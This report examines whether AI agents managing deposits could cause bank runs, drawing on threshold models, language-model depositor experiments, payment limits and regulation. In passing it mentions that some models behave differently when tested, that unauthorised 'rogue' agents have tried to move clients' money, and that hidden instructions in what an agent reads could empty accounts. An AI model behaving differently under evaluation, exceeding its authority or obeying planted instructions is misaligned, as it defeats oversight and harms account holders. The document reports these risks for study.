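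In *Noisy Sunspots and Bank Runs*, Gu (2010) found a similar contrast in a model of panics. Either everyone runs or no one does when all depositors see the same signal, but a partial run is also possible when each sees a slightly different private version.

Trading simulations show that a shared error can push prices away from an asset's true value. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (Ross, So and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated market for one asset in which language models traded. When the models had accurate information, the price stayed closer to the asset's true value as the share of traders that were models rose. The researchers then gave every model the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. With only models trading, the pricing error rose to five to seven times the baseline. An agent that reads a false story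 about a bank could make a similar mistake, although a trader chooses how much to buy or sell and a depositor mostly chooses whether to withdraw.

### When agents reason about each other

Sharing a signal also changes what agents can infer about each other. An agent that privately estimates the severity at 58 can infer only roughly what the others have estimated, but if 58 is a published score, the agent knows that every agent with access to the score sees the same number.

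The difference matters in global games, the family of models that includes Goldstein and Pauzner's and Danielsson and Uthemann's. Their single run threshold can disappear when a public signal is precise enough. A published score of 58 could then be followed by calm or by a full run, depending on what agents expect each other to do. This applies only to agents that reason about other depositors. An agent with a fixed rule to withdraw at 60 and no feedback would not withdraw at 58.

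If AI improves investors' analysis of a bank, it may also give depositors' agents a better public signal on which to coordinate. Investors who know more about a bank trade more heavily on what they know, so its share price, which every agent can see, reflects more of their information. Better private analysis therefore does not necessarily make agents rely less on public signals.

Rajan and Ruaño (2026), in *Social Contagion and Bank Runs*, doubted that global games could reliably capture a modern run. Depositors now learn from official announcements, private networks and social media, and the run itself changes what people post. A modeller must specify what each depositor knows and what she knows about other depositors' knowledge, and small mistakes can change the result. Global games are therefore more useful for explaining why shared signals are dangerous than for estimating the probability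 of a run on a particular bank.

### Agents that do not always give the same answer

A language model may give different answers to the same question. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020) adds this kind of randomness to Granovetter's model. A person's chance of joining rises smoothly around her threshold instead of jumping from zero to one. If nobody in a rioting crowd has a threshold of 1, someone with a higher threshold may still join early and keep the riot going. Group behaviour then depends less on the exact thresholds and becomes easier to predict. Randomness can also start a cascade in a group where nobody would otherwise go first.

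Applied to deposits, their formula would give an agent's chance of withdrawing at each check as

1/(1 + e^(0.2 × (60 − s))),

if its threshold is 60, there is no feedback and 0.2 sets how sharply the chance rises. At a severity of 50, the chance is about 12 per cent. After three independent checks, about 32 per cent of the agents would have left, enough to take the example bank past its tipping point. That would take three months if agents checked monthly and three hours if they checked hourly. Macy and Evtushenko let people drop out of the riot again, but a depositor who has moved her money may have little reason to move it back. Frequent checking could therefore drain a bank even if the news never reached anyone's threshold. An agent with a fixed numerical rule and the same data at every check would not have this problem.

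### What would make agents alike

Default settings are the simplest reason for thresholds to match. A company that sells agents might set one withdrawal trigger for all its customers, many of whom would never change it. Suppose 70 of 100 depositors keep a default of 60, while the other 30 choose thresholds spread evenly between 20 and 100. With k at 40, those 30 withdraw gradually as the news gets worse. Fifteen of them have withdrawn by the time severity reaches 54, and their withdrawals add 6 points of pressure, which brings the 70 to their default of 60. Withdrawals then jump from 15 per cent to 97 per cent. The early withdrawals give the bank some warning, but they also trigger the run at a severity of 54, when it would have taken 60 if every depositor had kept the default.

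Agents from different companies may also end up with the same threshold if thousands of customers paste in a popular prompt that tells an agent to withdraw at the first serious sign of trouble. The models could still differ in what they classify as serious. A shared data feed reduces those differences by giving agents the same facts at the same moment, and a ready-made risk score reduces them further.

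Agents built on the same base model may also interpret the facts in the same way. *The Self Driving Portfolio* (2026), which describes a system of 21 agents that build investment portfolios, warns that agents with a common base model may share errors that they miss when reviewing each other's work. Using several base models might help, but different companies' models can resemble each other too. Ross and colleagues gave seven models 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was more similar between pairs of more capable models. Whether the two models came from the same company made no significant difference, though seven models give only 21 pairs, too few to rule out a modest effect.

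Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a preprint by an independent researcher, estimated how much variety would remain among millions of AI agents that manage investments. As the number of clients grows, the number of independent decision-makers that would produce the same variation in the average view approaches

1/((1 − h)(ρ + (1 − ρ)H)).

Here h is the share of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances, ρ is the share of the models' variation that is common to all providers, and H is the chance that two random clients use the same provider. With h at 0.4, ρ at 0.48 and H at 0.66 (based on chatbot use in September 2026), the formula gives about 2.0. If no two clients shared a provider, the result would rise only to 3.5. Doubling h to 0.8 and keeping H at 0.66 would raise it to about 6. In this formula, greater attention to clients' circumstances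 can add more variety than a wider choice of providers.

In Kohli's simulations, automatic rules, not shared views, caused selling across the whole market. These rules included cutting risk when prices became volatile or losses grew. Making the providers more diverse changed the worst market-wide selling by only 0.2 per cent. A withdrawal trigger is also an automatic rule, so this finding supports the concern about common defaults. It is less reassuring about shared models, because Kohli also found that shared views made agents crowd into and out of particular shares. A run on one bank is more like an exit from one share than a fall in the whole market, since depositors who leave a weak bank usually move their money to another one.

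### What would keep them apart

Customers' circumstances could make agents differ even if they used the same model. A household with $3,000 in an insured account has little reason to leave at any level of bad news, while a company with $10 million has a great deal to lose. Another company might need to keep its account open until it has paid its staff on Friday, or have a loan that requires it to keep deposits at the bank. Agents would respond to these differences only if they knew about them and their instructions allowed it. An agent that applied its maker's default would treat all three customers alike.

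Models can also be equally accurate overall and still disagree about individual cases, a finding that *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) attributes to earlier work by Black and colleagues. Two agents could each identify 80 per cent of weak banks but miss different ones, so their customers would leave some of the same banks, but not all.

Two agents can agree often without sharing a flaw. If each judges 80 per cent of banks correctly and their errors are unrelated, they will both be right about 64 per cent of banks and both wrong about 4 per cent, so they will agree on 68 per cent. They may agree more often because some banks are easier to judge than others. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) argues that whether AI models in general agree too much depends on how much agreement one expected. The narrower test in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) is whether two models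 give the same answer when both are wrong. The closest equivalent for agents that manage deposits would be to give them the financial accounts of sound banks along with alarming but false news, and count how often they withdraw from the same bank.

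## What experiments with AI depositors have found

Researchers have begun to put language models in the role of depositors, give them bad news about a bank and count the withdrawals. In some of these experiments the model imitates a person, and in others it makes the decision itself. An accurate imitation of a frightened customer is good evidence of how customers behave, but weak evidence of what the same model would do if it managed a customer's savings and had been told to keep them safe.

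### Models that imitate people

Rajan and Ruaño simulated three banks, modelled on SVB, First Republic and a sounder regional bank, with 50 depositors each. A small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, played the depositors. In each round, a depositor saw the bank's cash and other assets, an estimate of its chance of default, the share of deposits withdrawn in the previous round, and recent posts from others in her network. She also knew whether her money was insured. She then withdrew her money or left it in the bank, and could write a post. The researchers based the network's structure on tweets from March 2023, when a few accounts produced most of the retweets about SVB.

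To find out what carries a run from one bank to another, the researchers tried 245 combinations of settings 20 times each, for a total of 4,900 trials. In some trials, they switched off one or more of the channels through which SVB's troubles could reach First Republic.

| Channels switched on | Runs in which First Republic failed, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| News spilling over from SVB | 1 |
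| Network inside each bank | 1 |
| Depositors linking the two banks | 4 |
| Linking depositors and network | 13 |
| All three | 17 |

Neither news about SVB nor a busy network inside each bank did much harm alone. The run spread when some depositors had ties to both banks, and far more often when the people around them were also talking to one another. Rajan and Ruaño also reported that First Republic went from usually surviving to usually failing once the strength of the news spillover passed about 0.10, a third of the level they chose for March 2023. This threshold must be an average over many settings, because with links and networks at their 2023 levels, First Republic failed in 13 of 20 simulations without any spillover.

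The researchers built part of the outcome into the model. A script made SVB deteriorate, and the regional bank, which never failed at the 2023 settings, had very few links to SVB, whose bad news reached it at a fifth of the strength. The detailed results for language-model depositors come from a single run, in which 81 per cent of uninsured depositors and 35 per cent of insured ones withdrew. SVB lost only 30 per cent of its deposits, so these rates may include requests that the bank never paid. A simple formula in place of the language model produced much the same pattern, including the tipping point. The experiment is therefore more informative about how rumours travel between banks than about AI.

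Sophia Kazinnik's *Bank Run, Interrupted* uses an AI model to imitate depositors and test what a bank should tell its customers. Kazinnik gave the simulated depositors demographic attributes, showed them a viral panic post and varied the message that followed. She also compared the model's answers with those of real people. According to the study's *Online Appendix*, the survey had eight versions, including an email and a text from the bank, and messages from the president and the Federal Reserve. Respondents said whether they would withdraw and why. Direct, personal messages from the bank with strong reassurance and explicit "survival clauses" substantially reduced the intention to withdraw.

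Banks could run the same test on agents, which may read the bank's email before their owners do, but the results might be quite different. A personal tone that reassures a simulated retired teacher may not affect an agent ordered to withdraw the money at the first sign of trouble. Models are also imperfect substitutes for people (*LLM Agents Do Not Replicate Human Market Traders*, 2025).

### Thirty copies of one model

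Kazinnik also worked on an experiment that comes closer to the question of how agents would behave. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues, in *Ex Machina*, the European Central Bank simulation mentioned earlier, had AI investors decide whether to take their money out of an investment fund. The fund has 50 investors, of whom 30 can choose. An investor who redeems gets 1, but the fund has to sell assets worth 1.25 to pay her. If W investors redeem, each one who stays gets

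2θ × (50 − 1.25W)/(50 − W),

where θ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of the fund. When θ is 0.6, staying pays more than redeeming as long as fewer than 20 others redeem. Below 0.5 everyone should leave, and above about 0.77 everyone should stay. Between those values the best choice depends on what the others do, as it does for Diamond and Dybvig's depositors.

The researchers gave identical instructions to 30 copies of R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. The copies all made the right choice when the fund was clearly weak or clearly strong, but they split in the middle range. Their written reasoning showed that they had worked out the break-even number correctly but had made different assumptions about what the others would do. Some stayed because they assumed that everyone would see the advantage of staying. Others redeemed, either because they assumed that each investor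 was as likely to leave as to stay or because they were preparing for the worst.

So agents that share a model and a prompt do not necessarily make the same decision. But a bank can fail even if only some of them withdraw. If half the agents in the bank with 100 depositors withdrew, it would be far past its tipping point of 28.

The disagreement disappeared when each copy received its own slightly inaccurate reading of θ instead of the true value, and this small uncertainty about the fund made the agents' behaviour easier to predict. All 30 then reasoned that investors would redeem if their reading fell below some threshold, as Goldstein and Pauzner's depositors do. With θ at 0.55, 16 redeemed and 14 stayed, but this time they differed because their readings differed.

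Anand and colleagues also tested Q-learning, a simpler kind of AI that learns by trial and error. It keeps a running value for each action and, after trying one, moves that action's value a tenth of the way towards the latest payoff. When the fund could fail and pay nothing, these agents learned to redeem even from funds so strong that staying was better whatever the others did.

Suppose a fund pays 2 with a probability of 80 per cent and otherwise nothing. Staying is worth 1.6 on average, while redeeming pays 1. But if an agent that learns from experience values staying at 1.6, five failures in a row cut its estimate to 0.94, and it then prefers to redeem. Because it now rarely stays, it sees few of the good results that would correct the mistake. The chance of five straight failures is only 1 in 3,125, but the agents trained for 500,000 rounds. Language models avoided this mistake because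 they calculated the average payoff instead of learning it from experience.

### A run that builds over several rounds

The fund's investors decided only once, so none of them could react to other investors' withdrawals. In *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents*, Fu, Xu and Ren (2026) let withdrawals build up over up to 12 rounds and used seven models available in September 2026. Their bank has 15 depositors and holds cash worth 7.5 per cent of deposits. Its other assets fetch 85 cents on the dollar if it sells them early. These proportions closely match those Rajan and Ruaño calculated for SVB. A depositor gets $1 if she withdraws and about $1.11 if she stays to the end and the bank survives.

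This bank becomes insolvent once it has lost 57 per cent of its deposits, so it is sturdier than the bank with 100 depositors. If it fails just past that point, the depositors who stayed get about 84 cents each. A depositor who could choose only once would do better to stay unless she thought the chance of failure was above roughly 41 per cent.

Even so, the bank failed in 27 of 35 runs. Fu and colleagues also ran a test in which lenders decided whether to renew their loans to a borrower as the loans fell due, and the borrower failed in 29 of 35 runs. In each run, a single model played all the depositors or lenders.

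| Model | Bank survived | Bank survived when depositors could form a coalition | Borrower survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| MiniMax-M3 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |

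Five runs are too few to rank the models. A bank that survives none of five runs could have a true survival rate as high as 43 per cent, and one that survives all five could have a rate as low as 57 per cent. DeepSeek's depositors were probably less prone to withdraw than those of the four models whose bank always failed, but the difference between surviving none and two of five runs could easily be chance.

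Two features of the design made failure more likely. In each round, a depositor gave a probability of withdrawing instead of choosing to stay or leave, and the software then drew the outcome at random. If every depositor gave a probability of just 7 per cent each time, about 58 per cent would have left by the twelfth round, which is enough to break the bank. The models gave much higher probabilities, with the average rising towards 53 per cent. The instructions may have encouraged this, because they included a reminder to every depositor that heavy withdrawals "may indicate elevated risk".

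The instructions also told each model that it was "simulating the behavior of a single depositor", so even this experiment doesn't cleanly separate imitating a depositor from acting for one.

Fu and colleagues then looked for ways to prevent the failures. The most successful let depositors join a coalition whose members had to give several rounds' notice before withdrawing. With this option, the bank survived in 26 of 35 trials. Some of this improvement came directly from the notice rule. The bank fails after losing 8.5 of its 15 units of deposits, so it is safe while members have locked in more than 6.5, and they locked in 6.35 on average in the first round. But depositors outside the coalition also became less likely to withdraw, and their probability of doing so stayed near 20 per cent.

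Paying depositors to stay worked less well, and the bank survived in 19 of 35 runs. The promised payments added to what the bank owed, so it made few offers.

### No fixed AI temperament

The results above don't support sorting models into those that are generally prone to runs and those that aren't, so a supervisor couldn't simply approve the second group. With DeepSeek's model, the bank survived every time but the borrower never did. With Claude Sonnet 5, the bank always failed, but the borrower survived three times out of five.

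Fu and colleagues ran DeepSeek's model at low reasoning effort because, at high effort, it often failed to finish its reasoning within the allowed length. The experiment therefore cannot show whether the tendency not to withdraw in the bank run came from the model itself or from the shorter reasoning.

Wording also affected how many copies of R1 redeemed. Fewer did so when Anand and colleagues kept the mathematics of the fund but removed every mention of funds and investors. They suspected that training on human feedback had made the model more cautious about money, and that the financial wording had triggered this caution. A third version, which described the fund in plain language without equations, made no significant difference.

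Instructions also affected the results of the herding experiment discussed earlier, in which language models copied others less than finance professionals did. Hansen and Lee (2025), in *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI*, averaged results from four models that are now old: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Amazon's Nova Pro. The models relied too heavily on their private information and sometimes lost money by ignoring what other traders' choices revealed. When the researchers added guidance on how to maximise profit, the models followed others when doing so was profitable, though still not readily. An agent that manages someone's savings will probably have similar instructions, so the low rates of herding in the basic version may understate how much such agents would herd.

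Hansen and Lee also changed the colours that stood for good and bad news. The models behaved much as before when green meant good and red meant bad, but they gave very few rational answers when the colours were reversed, even though the instructions explained what each colour meant. A bank's warning page or a risk score with an unusual colour scheme could conceivably confuse an agent in the same way.

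What agents know about each other seems to have an especially large effect. When copies of R1 received private readings, they went from disagreeing to sharing a method of reasoning. In one of Fu's experimental runs, a Claude depositor that had made no commitment put its chance of withdrawing at 5 per cent, citing how much other depositors had committed and the absence of withdrawals. Giving agents reliable information about how many others are staying might therefore do more to prevent a bank run than choosing a model less prone to withdraw. Bad information of this kind could also start one.

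These experiments suggest that language models can cause a run on a solvent bank without being told to, and in one small experiment current models often did. Models can also leave a sound bank alone. Testing a model without the instructions, data and settings of the product that customers use would be a poor way to predict which will happen.

### How similar the models' answers are

Synchronized withdrawals require agents to behave alike, and some evidence suggests that copies of one model behave more alike than people do. *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?* (del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes, 2025) reports market experiments in which each model's decision moved the price that the others saw next. The models' answers varied less than people's, according to Hansen and Lee's summary of the results. Rajan and Ruaño noticed the same thing when they compared GPT-4.1 mini with human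 subjects in a laboratory bank run. Like the human subjects, GPT-4.1 mini withdrew more often when the bank was very fragile, but it made fewer odd choices. In the threshold model, fewer odd choices mean a narrower spread of thresholds, and so a later but more sudden run.

Different models are harder to compare. The bank failed in every run with four of Fu's seven models, but a failure shows only that enough depositors left at some point. Those models could have withdrawn in different rounds and for different reasons. The experiment also never put two models in the same bank, so it cannot show whether a mixture would be safer. *Machine Spirits* (2026) raised a similar doubt about AI trading experiments, in which markets may look stable only because the traders are too uniform. It argued for studying mixed populations of AI systems and people, whose reactions to each other could make markets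 more volatile.

Similarity can also be useful. Ross and colleagues saw more accurate prices when their trading models had good information, and this held for all three families of models they tried. The equivalent for deposits would be agents that all correctly leave money in a sound bank.

### Project Logos and the experiment still needed

The Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, have started their own experiment, *Project Logos* (2026). It will place language models in a simulated market and compare them with managers that follow fixed rules. The partners want to find out how the models interpret information and what makes their decisions more or less alike. According to a BIS project poster, they also aim to study behaviour under stress and test ways to change it. Breeden said the work could explore whether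 agents' goals should include the public interest. The BIS listed the project as ongoing in June 2026 and gave no results.

Logos should help show which features of an agent's design lead to herding. But its agents manage investment portfolios, not deposits, so its findings will need checking before anyone applies them to bank runs.

None of the experiments described here gave an agent an owner, a real account and a payment it could not take back. A test with all three would need a mock bank, because false news about a real one could start a real run. Volunteers who already use deposit-managing agents would each deposit a few hundred dollars. Their agents would keep their usual models, default settings and standing instructions, and would have permission to move the money without asking. All the agents would then receive the same alarming news at a time the volunteers did not know in advance.

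The researchers would record when each agent received the news, when it decided and when it paid. They could compare sound banks with weak ones, insured balances with uninsured ones, and a single model with a mixture of models. They could also show the bank's outflows to only some of the agents. Real permissions matter because, as Breeden noted, there is evidence that some models behave differently when tested.

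Such a test would have to be large. Depositors in the same run of the experiment influence one another, so each run counts as one observation. Estimating a bank's failure rate to within 10 percentage points takes about 100 runs. With 50 volunteers in each, a single version of the experiment would need 5,000 people. Reusing volunteers would reduce that number, but they might change their agents' instructions after the first false alarm.

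## How much money agents can move today, and how quickly

Volunteers for such a test would have trouble finding a suitable agent. In December 2026, most AI products that connected to American bank accounts could read a balance but not move money, and several of the largest banks were blocking those that tried.

### Products that read and products that pay

OpenAI released a finance feature in ChatGPT to paying American users in May and June 2026. It reads balances, transactions, investments and debts through Plaid but cannot change anything in the accounts, according to OpenAI's *A new personal finance experience in ChatGPT* (2026). OpenAI says ChatGPT cannot move money, pay bills, trade or open accounts. Anthropic began testing a similar read-only feature in Claude in November, as Engadget's *Now Claude can help with your finances too* reported. Perplexity's connection is also read-only,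 according to PYMNTS's *Perplexity Uses Plaid to Personalize Financial Insights*.

Meta's Muse is harder to classify. Press reports described its Plaid connection as read-only, and Plaid's own account fits that description. *Plaid powers Meta's new AI agent, Muse* (McGuirk, 2026) names four Plaid products, all of which supply data and do not send payments.

But Muse can also get into an account through a browser, where it can fill in forms and use passwords that its owner has stored, according to Meta's *Introducing Muse* (2026). It could therefore log in to a bank's website much as a customer does. A separate program called Sentinel allows each action, blocks it or sends it to the user for approval, and users can grant permission to read but not to act, according to Axios' *Meta debuts Muse, its long-planned personal AI agent* (2026). Meta promised that Muse would check with its owner before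 sensitive actions, such as emails and purchases. If Muse also checks before every bank transfer, it is not a deposit-managing agent in the sense used here. In the run that Bill Foster imagined at 2 a.m. on a Sunday, it could not move any money until its owner woke up and approved the transfer.

Muse can spend money more easily than it can move savings. Stripe, a payments company, lets it check out at more than a million businesses. For other purchases, Stripe issues a single-use card that works only for the purchase the customer approved. These payments take money out of a bank, but only in the amounts people spend on shopping. Even shopping was difficult at first. PYMNTS's *Meta's Muse Can't Order a Pizza Without Help* reports that Muse struggled with all three basic errands testers gave it in September.

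JPMorgan is piloting a tool called Smart Cash that forecasts a customer's cash flow and moves their money to earn more interest, according to The Paypers' *JPMorgan Chase blocks outside AI agents from accounts* (2026). But a bank has little reason to design such a tool to move money out if the bank were in trouble.

Company software has been able to move money for much longer. A treasury management system collects a firm's balances from all its banks and sends them payment orders, using credentials the banks issue. Many firms also have automatic sweeps that move cash above a set level every evening. Large payments usually need approval from one or two employees and can often go only to accounts on an approved list. An AI model that could release payments within those rules would be a deposit-managing agent with access to millions of dollars. JPMorgan's block, as the bank described it, concerned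 agents acting for retail customers, so it doesn't show how the bank would treat a company's own software.

| Product, late 2026 | Reads balances | Moves deposits |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity | Yes | No |
| Muse through Plaid | Yes | No |
| Muse through a browser | If the bank lets it in | Possibly, with the user's approval |
| JPMorgan's Smart Cash (pilot) | Yes | Yes |
| Company treasury systems | Yes | Yes, under the company's approval rules |

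### Asking for advice and handing over control

OpenAI reported in May that more than 200 million people a month ask ChatGPT about budgets, investments and other money matters. Only some of them have connected an account, and ChatGPT cannot move money for any of them. Its advice could still contribute to a run if millions of people asked whether their bank was safe and got the same worrying answer, but they would have to transfer the money themselves.

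Federal Reserve governor Christopher Waller drew a similar line in a speech at Sibos, a banking conference in Miami, in September 2026. In what he called the agent-assisted model, software helps a customer search, but she decides and pays. In the agent-delegated model, she authorises the software to shop and pay within limits she has set. He said the whole field was in an early phase and expected people to use agents first to pay businesses, according to The Tribune's *Agentic commerce could significantly reshape payments as adoption scales* (2026). He thought the biggest obstacle to delegation was trust, because buyers and sellers need to know that an agent has authority to pay and who is liable if it makes a mistake.

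Counts of agents that try to move savings are rare. National Law Review reported that Rick Wurster, who runs the brokerage Charles Schwab, said his firm blocks 10 to 20 attempts a week by unauthorised agents to move clients' money. If 20 attempts succeeded in a week and each moved $5,000, clients would withdraw $100,000, a trivial sum for a firm with tens of millions of accounts. Wurster's count excludes any agents that Schwab failed to recognise.

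### Agents at the bank's door

Banks may fail to recognise agents. An agent that logs in with a customer's password has all her permissions, and the bank keeps no separate record of what it did. Barr said in Milan that banks cannot tell whether the customer agreed. He was talking about agents "attempting to take actions in retail customer accounts", according to CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system*. Infobae reported that he asked for consent for each action, strict authentication and technical limits on what an agent can do.

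A senior bank official had also complained to Axios in October that banks struggled to tell agents apart and to distinguish those a customer had authorised from those that had gone rogue, according to Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026). Some agents had contacted bank call centres, according to International Business Times UK's *Unauthorized AI Agents Are Already Inside Bank Accounts*. But International Business Times UK's *US Banks Block AI Agents From Customer Accounts* noted that the reports did not establish widespread unauthorised transfers or customer losses, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had seen no rogue agents on its platforms.

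Banks differ in what they let outside agents do. JPMorgan's block stops agents from paying bills as well as sending money, according to Cybernews' *JPMorgan blocks outside AI agents from customer accounts*. Schwab is building connections that will let outside agents see balances but not start transactions. Bank of America wants a human to approve money leaving an account, The Paypers reported. Wells Fargo's terms from 24 November 2026 let customers use agents at their own risk and treat every transaction an agent starts as authorised by the customer. The bank can cut off an agent's access at any time.

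These blocks affect only payments started from the customer's old bank. A customer can also open an account at a new bank and ask it to pull money from the old one through ACH, the older American payment network. An agent that worked with the new bank could start such a transfer without logging in to the old bank's website. ACH payments usually take between several hours and a few business days, and the new bank may hold the money for longer. So blocking logins does more to prevent an outflow in minutes than one over a week.

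### The money within reach

American households had about $5.4 trillion in current accounts in mid-2026. One per cent of that is $54 billion, more than SVB's customers asked to withdraw on 9 March 2023. But the money is spread over thousands of banks, and deposit insurance covers most of it.

The FDIC estimates that the uninsured share of domestic deposits fell from its 2021 peak to roughly 40 per cent by the end of 2024. If that share has not changed much, between $7 trillion and $8 trillion of the $20.5 trillion in American banks is uninsured, much of it in company accounts that consumer apps don't manage.

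### From the decision to the payment

Suppose a customer has given an agent her bank password, and the bank does not block the agent. At 9 p.m. on a Friday, the agent tries to move $40,000 out of her account.

A bank may send a one-time code to a customer's phone when someone logs in from an unfamiliar device. The agent can get past this check if the customer has already approved the device or lets the agent read her messages. Banks also often run extra checks on the first payment to a new account, so an agent can move money much faster if its owner has already linked an account at a second bank.

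American banks commonly limit how much a consumer can send online in a day, and an agent using her login faces the same limit. If the limit is $5,000, moving $40,000 takes eight days. Splitting the transfer into smaller payments would not speed this up, because the limit applies to the day's total.

Fraud checks may stop the payment too. Waller pointed out that banks designed their fraud systems around human behaviour and might have to recalibrate them for agents. Until they do, thousands of similar orders in the same minute could look like an attack, and a bank that froze them would slow a run by accident. If banks got better at recognising legitimate agents, they would lose that protection.

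An order that passes all these checks goes to a payment system. Operators had set these hours and ceilings by the end of 2025:

| System | Open | Largest single payment |
|---|---|---|
| FedNow and RTP (US, instant) | Always | $10 million |
| Same Day ACH (US) | Business days | $1 million |
| Fedwire (US, wholesale) | 9 p.m. the evening before a business day to 7 p.m. Eastern | Just under $10 billion |
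| Faster Payments (UK, instant) | Always | £1 million |
| CHAPS (UK, wholesale) | 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. on business days | No limit |
| SEPA Instant (euro area) | Always | No practical limit since October 2025 |
| T2 (euro area, wholesale) | 2:30 a.m. to 6 p.m. Central European time on business days | No limit |

Our customer's agent can't use Fedwire until Sunday evening because it closed at 7 p.m. on Friday. FedNow and RTP are open, but the agent can use them only if her bank sends payments through them, and many banks on FedNow have signed up only to receive. Banks can also cap payments well below the network's limit, and they usually do for consumers.

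Limits on instant-payment networks have risen quickly. When SVB failed in 2023, FedNow did not exist and an RTP payment could not exceed $1 million. A company can now send up to $10 million in a single payment at any hour, if its bank allows it. In the euro area, banks must deliver an instant payment within ten seconds, and customers can choose their own limits. The ten-second deadline leaves a bank little time to investigate a suspicious order, though it can still refuse one. British banks have more time because the law lets them delay a payment for up to 72 hours longer than usual when they have reasonable grounds to suspect fraud.

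### Who may authorise an agent

American rules on access to customers' bank data are unfinished. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) issued a rule, known as Section 1033, requiring banks to share a customer's data with third parties the customer had authorised. Bank trade groups sued the same day, a federal court stopped the bureau from enforcing the rule, and the first compliance date, 1 April 2026, passed without effect. In August 2026 the bureau sent a revised proposal to the White House for review. According to National Law Review, the bureau still has to decide who counts as a customer's authorised representative and whether banks may charge for access.

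A final rule could give agents an approved channel with their own permissions and limits. Banks could then recognise agents and count the customers using them, which is almost impossible when agents log in with customers' passwords. Meta is developing a protocol called Poppy that would notify a company when an agent is acting for a customer. Identifying agents would also make it easier for them to operate, so they could move more money even as supervision improved.

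Britain's competition authority required the nine largest banks to support sweeping, which means automatic transfers between a customer's own accounts. The customer authenticates once and sets a maximum for each payment and each period. An authorised firm can then move her money without asking again, including to savings at another bank. An AI agent connected to such a firm could meet the definition of a deposit-managing agent without having her password. In the EU, a licensed firm can start a payment for a customer, but she usually has to authenticate each one.

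US policymakers have not settled who is liable for an AI agent's transfers. Senator Ruben Gallego asked Rebekah Jurata, a nominee for a senior post at the US Treasury, who should be responsible if a rogue agent made a transfer, and what should happen if agents watching for risk started a bank run. She took no firm position on either question, according to FedScoop's *Treasury nominee noncommittal on responsibility for rogue AI agents in accounts*. The Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, argued that agents should not yet have access to accounts, because a fraudster could empty an account by slipping instructions into what an agent reads.

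### How much could leave in an hour

The limits above imply a rough ceiling on a run by agents. A hypothetical mid-sized bank has $50 billion of deposits, half from 2.5 million households with $10,000 each and half from 10,000 companies with $2.5 million each. About 45 per cent of its deposits are uninsured, close to the national share. If its tipping point is 28 per cent, the same as for the bank with 100 depositors, it cannot repay everyone in full once $14 billion has been withdrawn.

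Assume that the bank limits each household to $5,000 a day and each company to $1 million, and that fraud checks stop nothing. If a share a of both groups has agents that all withdraw in the same hour, the outflow is

a × (2.5 million × $5,000 + 10,000 × $1 million) = a × $22.5 billion.

Without the limits, it would be a × $50 billion.

| Share of customers whose agents withdraw | Outflow with daily limits | Outflow without limits |
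|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2.25 billion (4.5% of deposits) | $5 billion (10%) |
| 28% | $6.3 billion (12.6%) | $14 billion (28%) |
| 50% | $11.25 billion (22.5%) | $25 billion (50%) |
| 63% | $14.2 billion (28.4%) | $31.5 billion (63%) |

Under these limits, the bank would reach the tipping point within an hour only if agents acting for just over 62 per cent of customers withdrew together. The actual outflow would be smaller, because balances are unequal and many households have less than $5,000 to move.

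Consumer agents in late 2026 come nowhere near this. If one household in a thousand had an agent that could move money, and no company did, the bank would lose $12.5 million, or 0.025 per cent of its deposits. One in a thousand is a guess, but if the true share were a hundred times higher, the bank would still lose only 2.5 per cent of its deposits.

The ceiling is less reassuring for a future in which agents are common, because daily limits reset. With half the customers using agents, the outflow stops at 22.5 per cent on the first day but reaches 45 per cent soon after midnight if the agents continue and the bank can still pay.

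The bank also cannot sell loans in an hour. If it holds 20 per cent of its deposits in cash, like the example bank, it has $10 billion to pay out. With the daily limits, that money runs out once 44 per cent of customers withdraw as much as they can. Without the limits, it runs out at 20 per cent. The bank then has to stop paying unless it can borrow at once.

Unequal balances matter most among companies, because a few hold far more than the average. If 1,000 of the 10,000 companies held $10 million each and the bank let them send payments up to the FedNow ceiling, their agents could use up all its cash with 1,000 payments. That is about 17 a minute for an hour, and it could happen even if none of the 2.5 million households had an agent.

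## Whether an agent should put its depositor before the banking system

If a thousand companies' agents withdrew all of a bank's cash in an hour, each agent would have done what its owner wanted, because no company wants its money to be there when the bank stops paying. But if the bank was sound, its depositors as a group would have lost money for no reason. The businesses that build these agents will have to decide whether an agent should ever leave its owner's money in a bank for the sake of other people.

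### When the two aims conflict

Suppose 20 of the bank's 100 depositors need their cash anyway, and one of the other 80 has an agent that must decide whether to withdraw her dollar. The table shows what she gets if the bank's loans are good and if they will repay only 90 cents on the dollar. If everyone tries to withdraw, the bank can pay only 76 of the 100 in either case, so a random place in the queue is worth 76 cents on average.

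| Other depositors who withdraw | She stays, sound bank | She stays, insolvent bank | She withdraws, either bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | $1.05 | $0.90 | $1.00 |
| 40 | $0.90 | $0.77 | $1.00 |
| All 99 | $0 | $0 | $0.76 on average |

At a sound bank, a depositor's best choice depends on what the others do, so game theorists call a run there a coordination game. People sometimes describe bank runs as a prisoner's dilemma, but in that game each player gains by defecting whatever the others do. Nobody has to make a sacrifice to keep a sound bank open. An agent that cares only about its owner's money will stay as long as it is confident that the others will, and staying then serves both its owner and the banking system.

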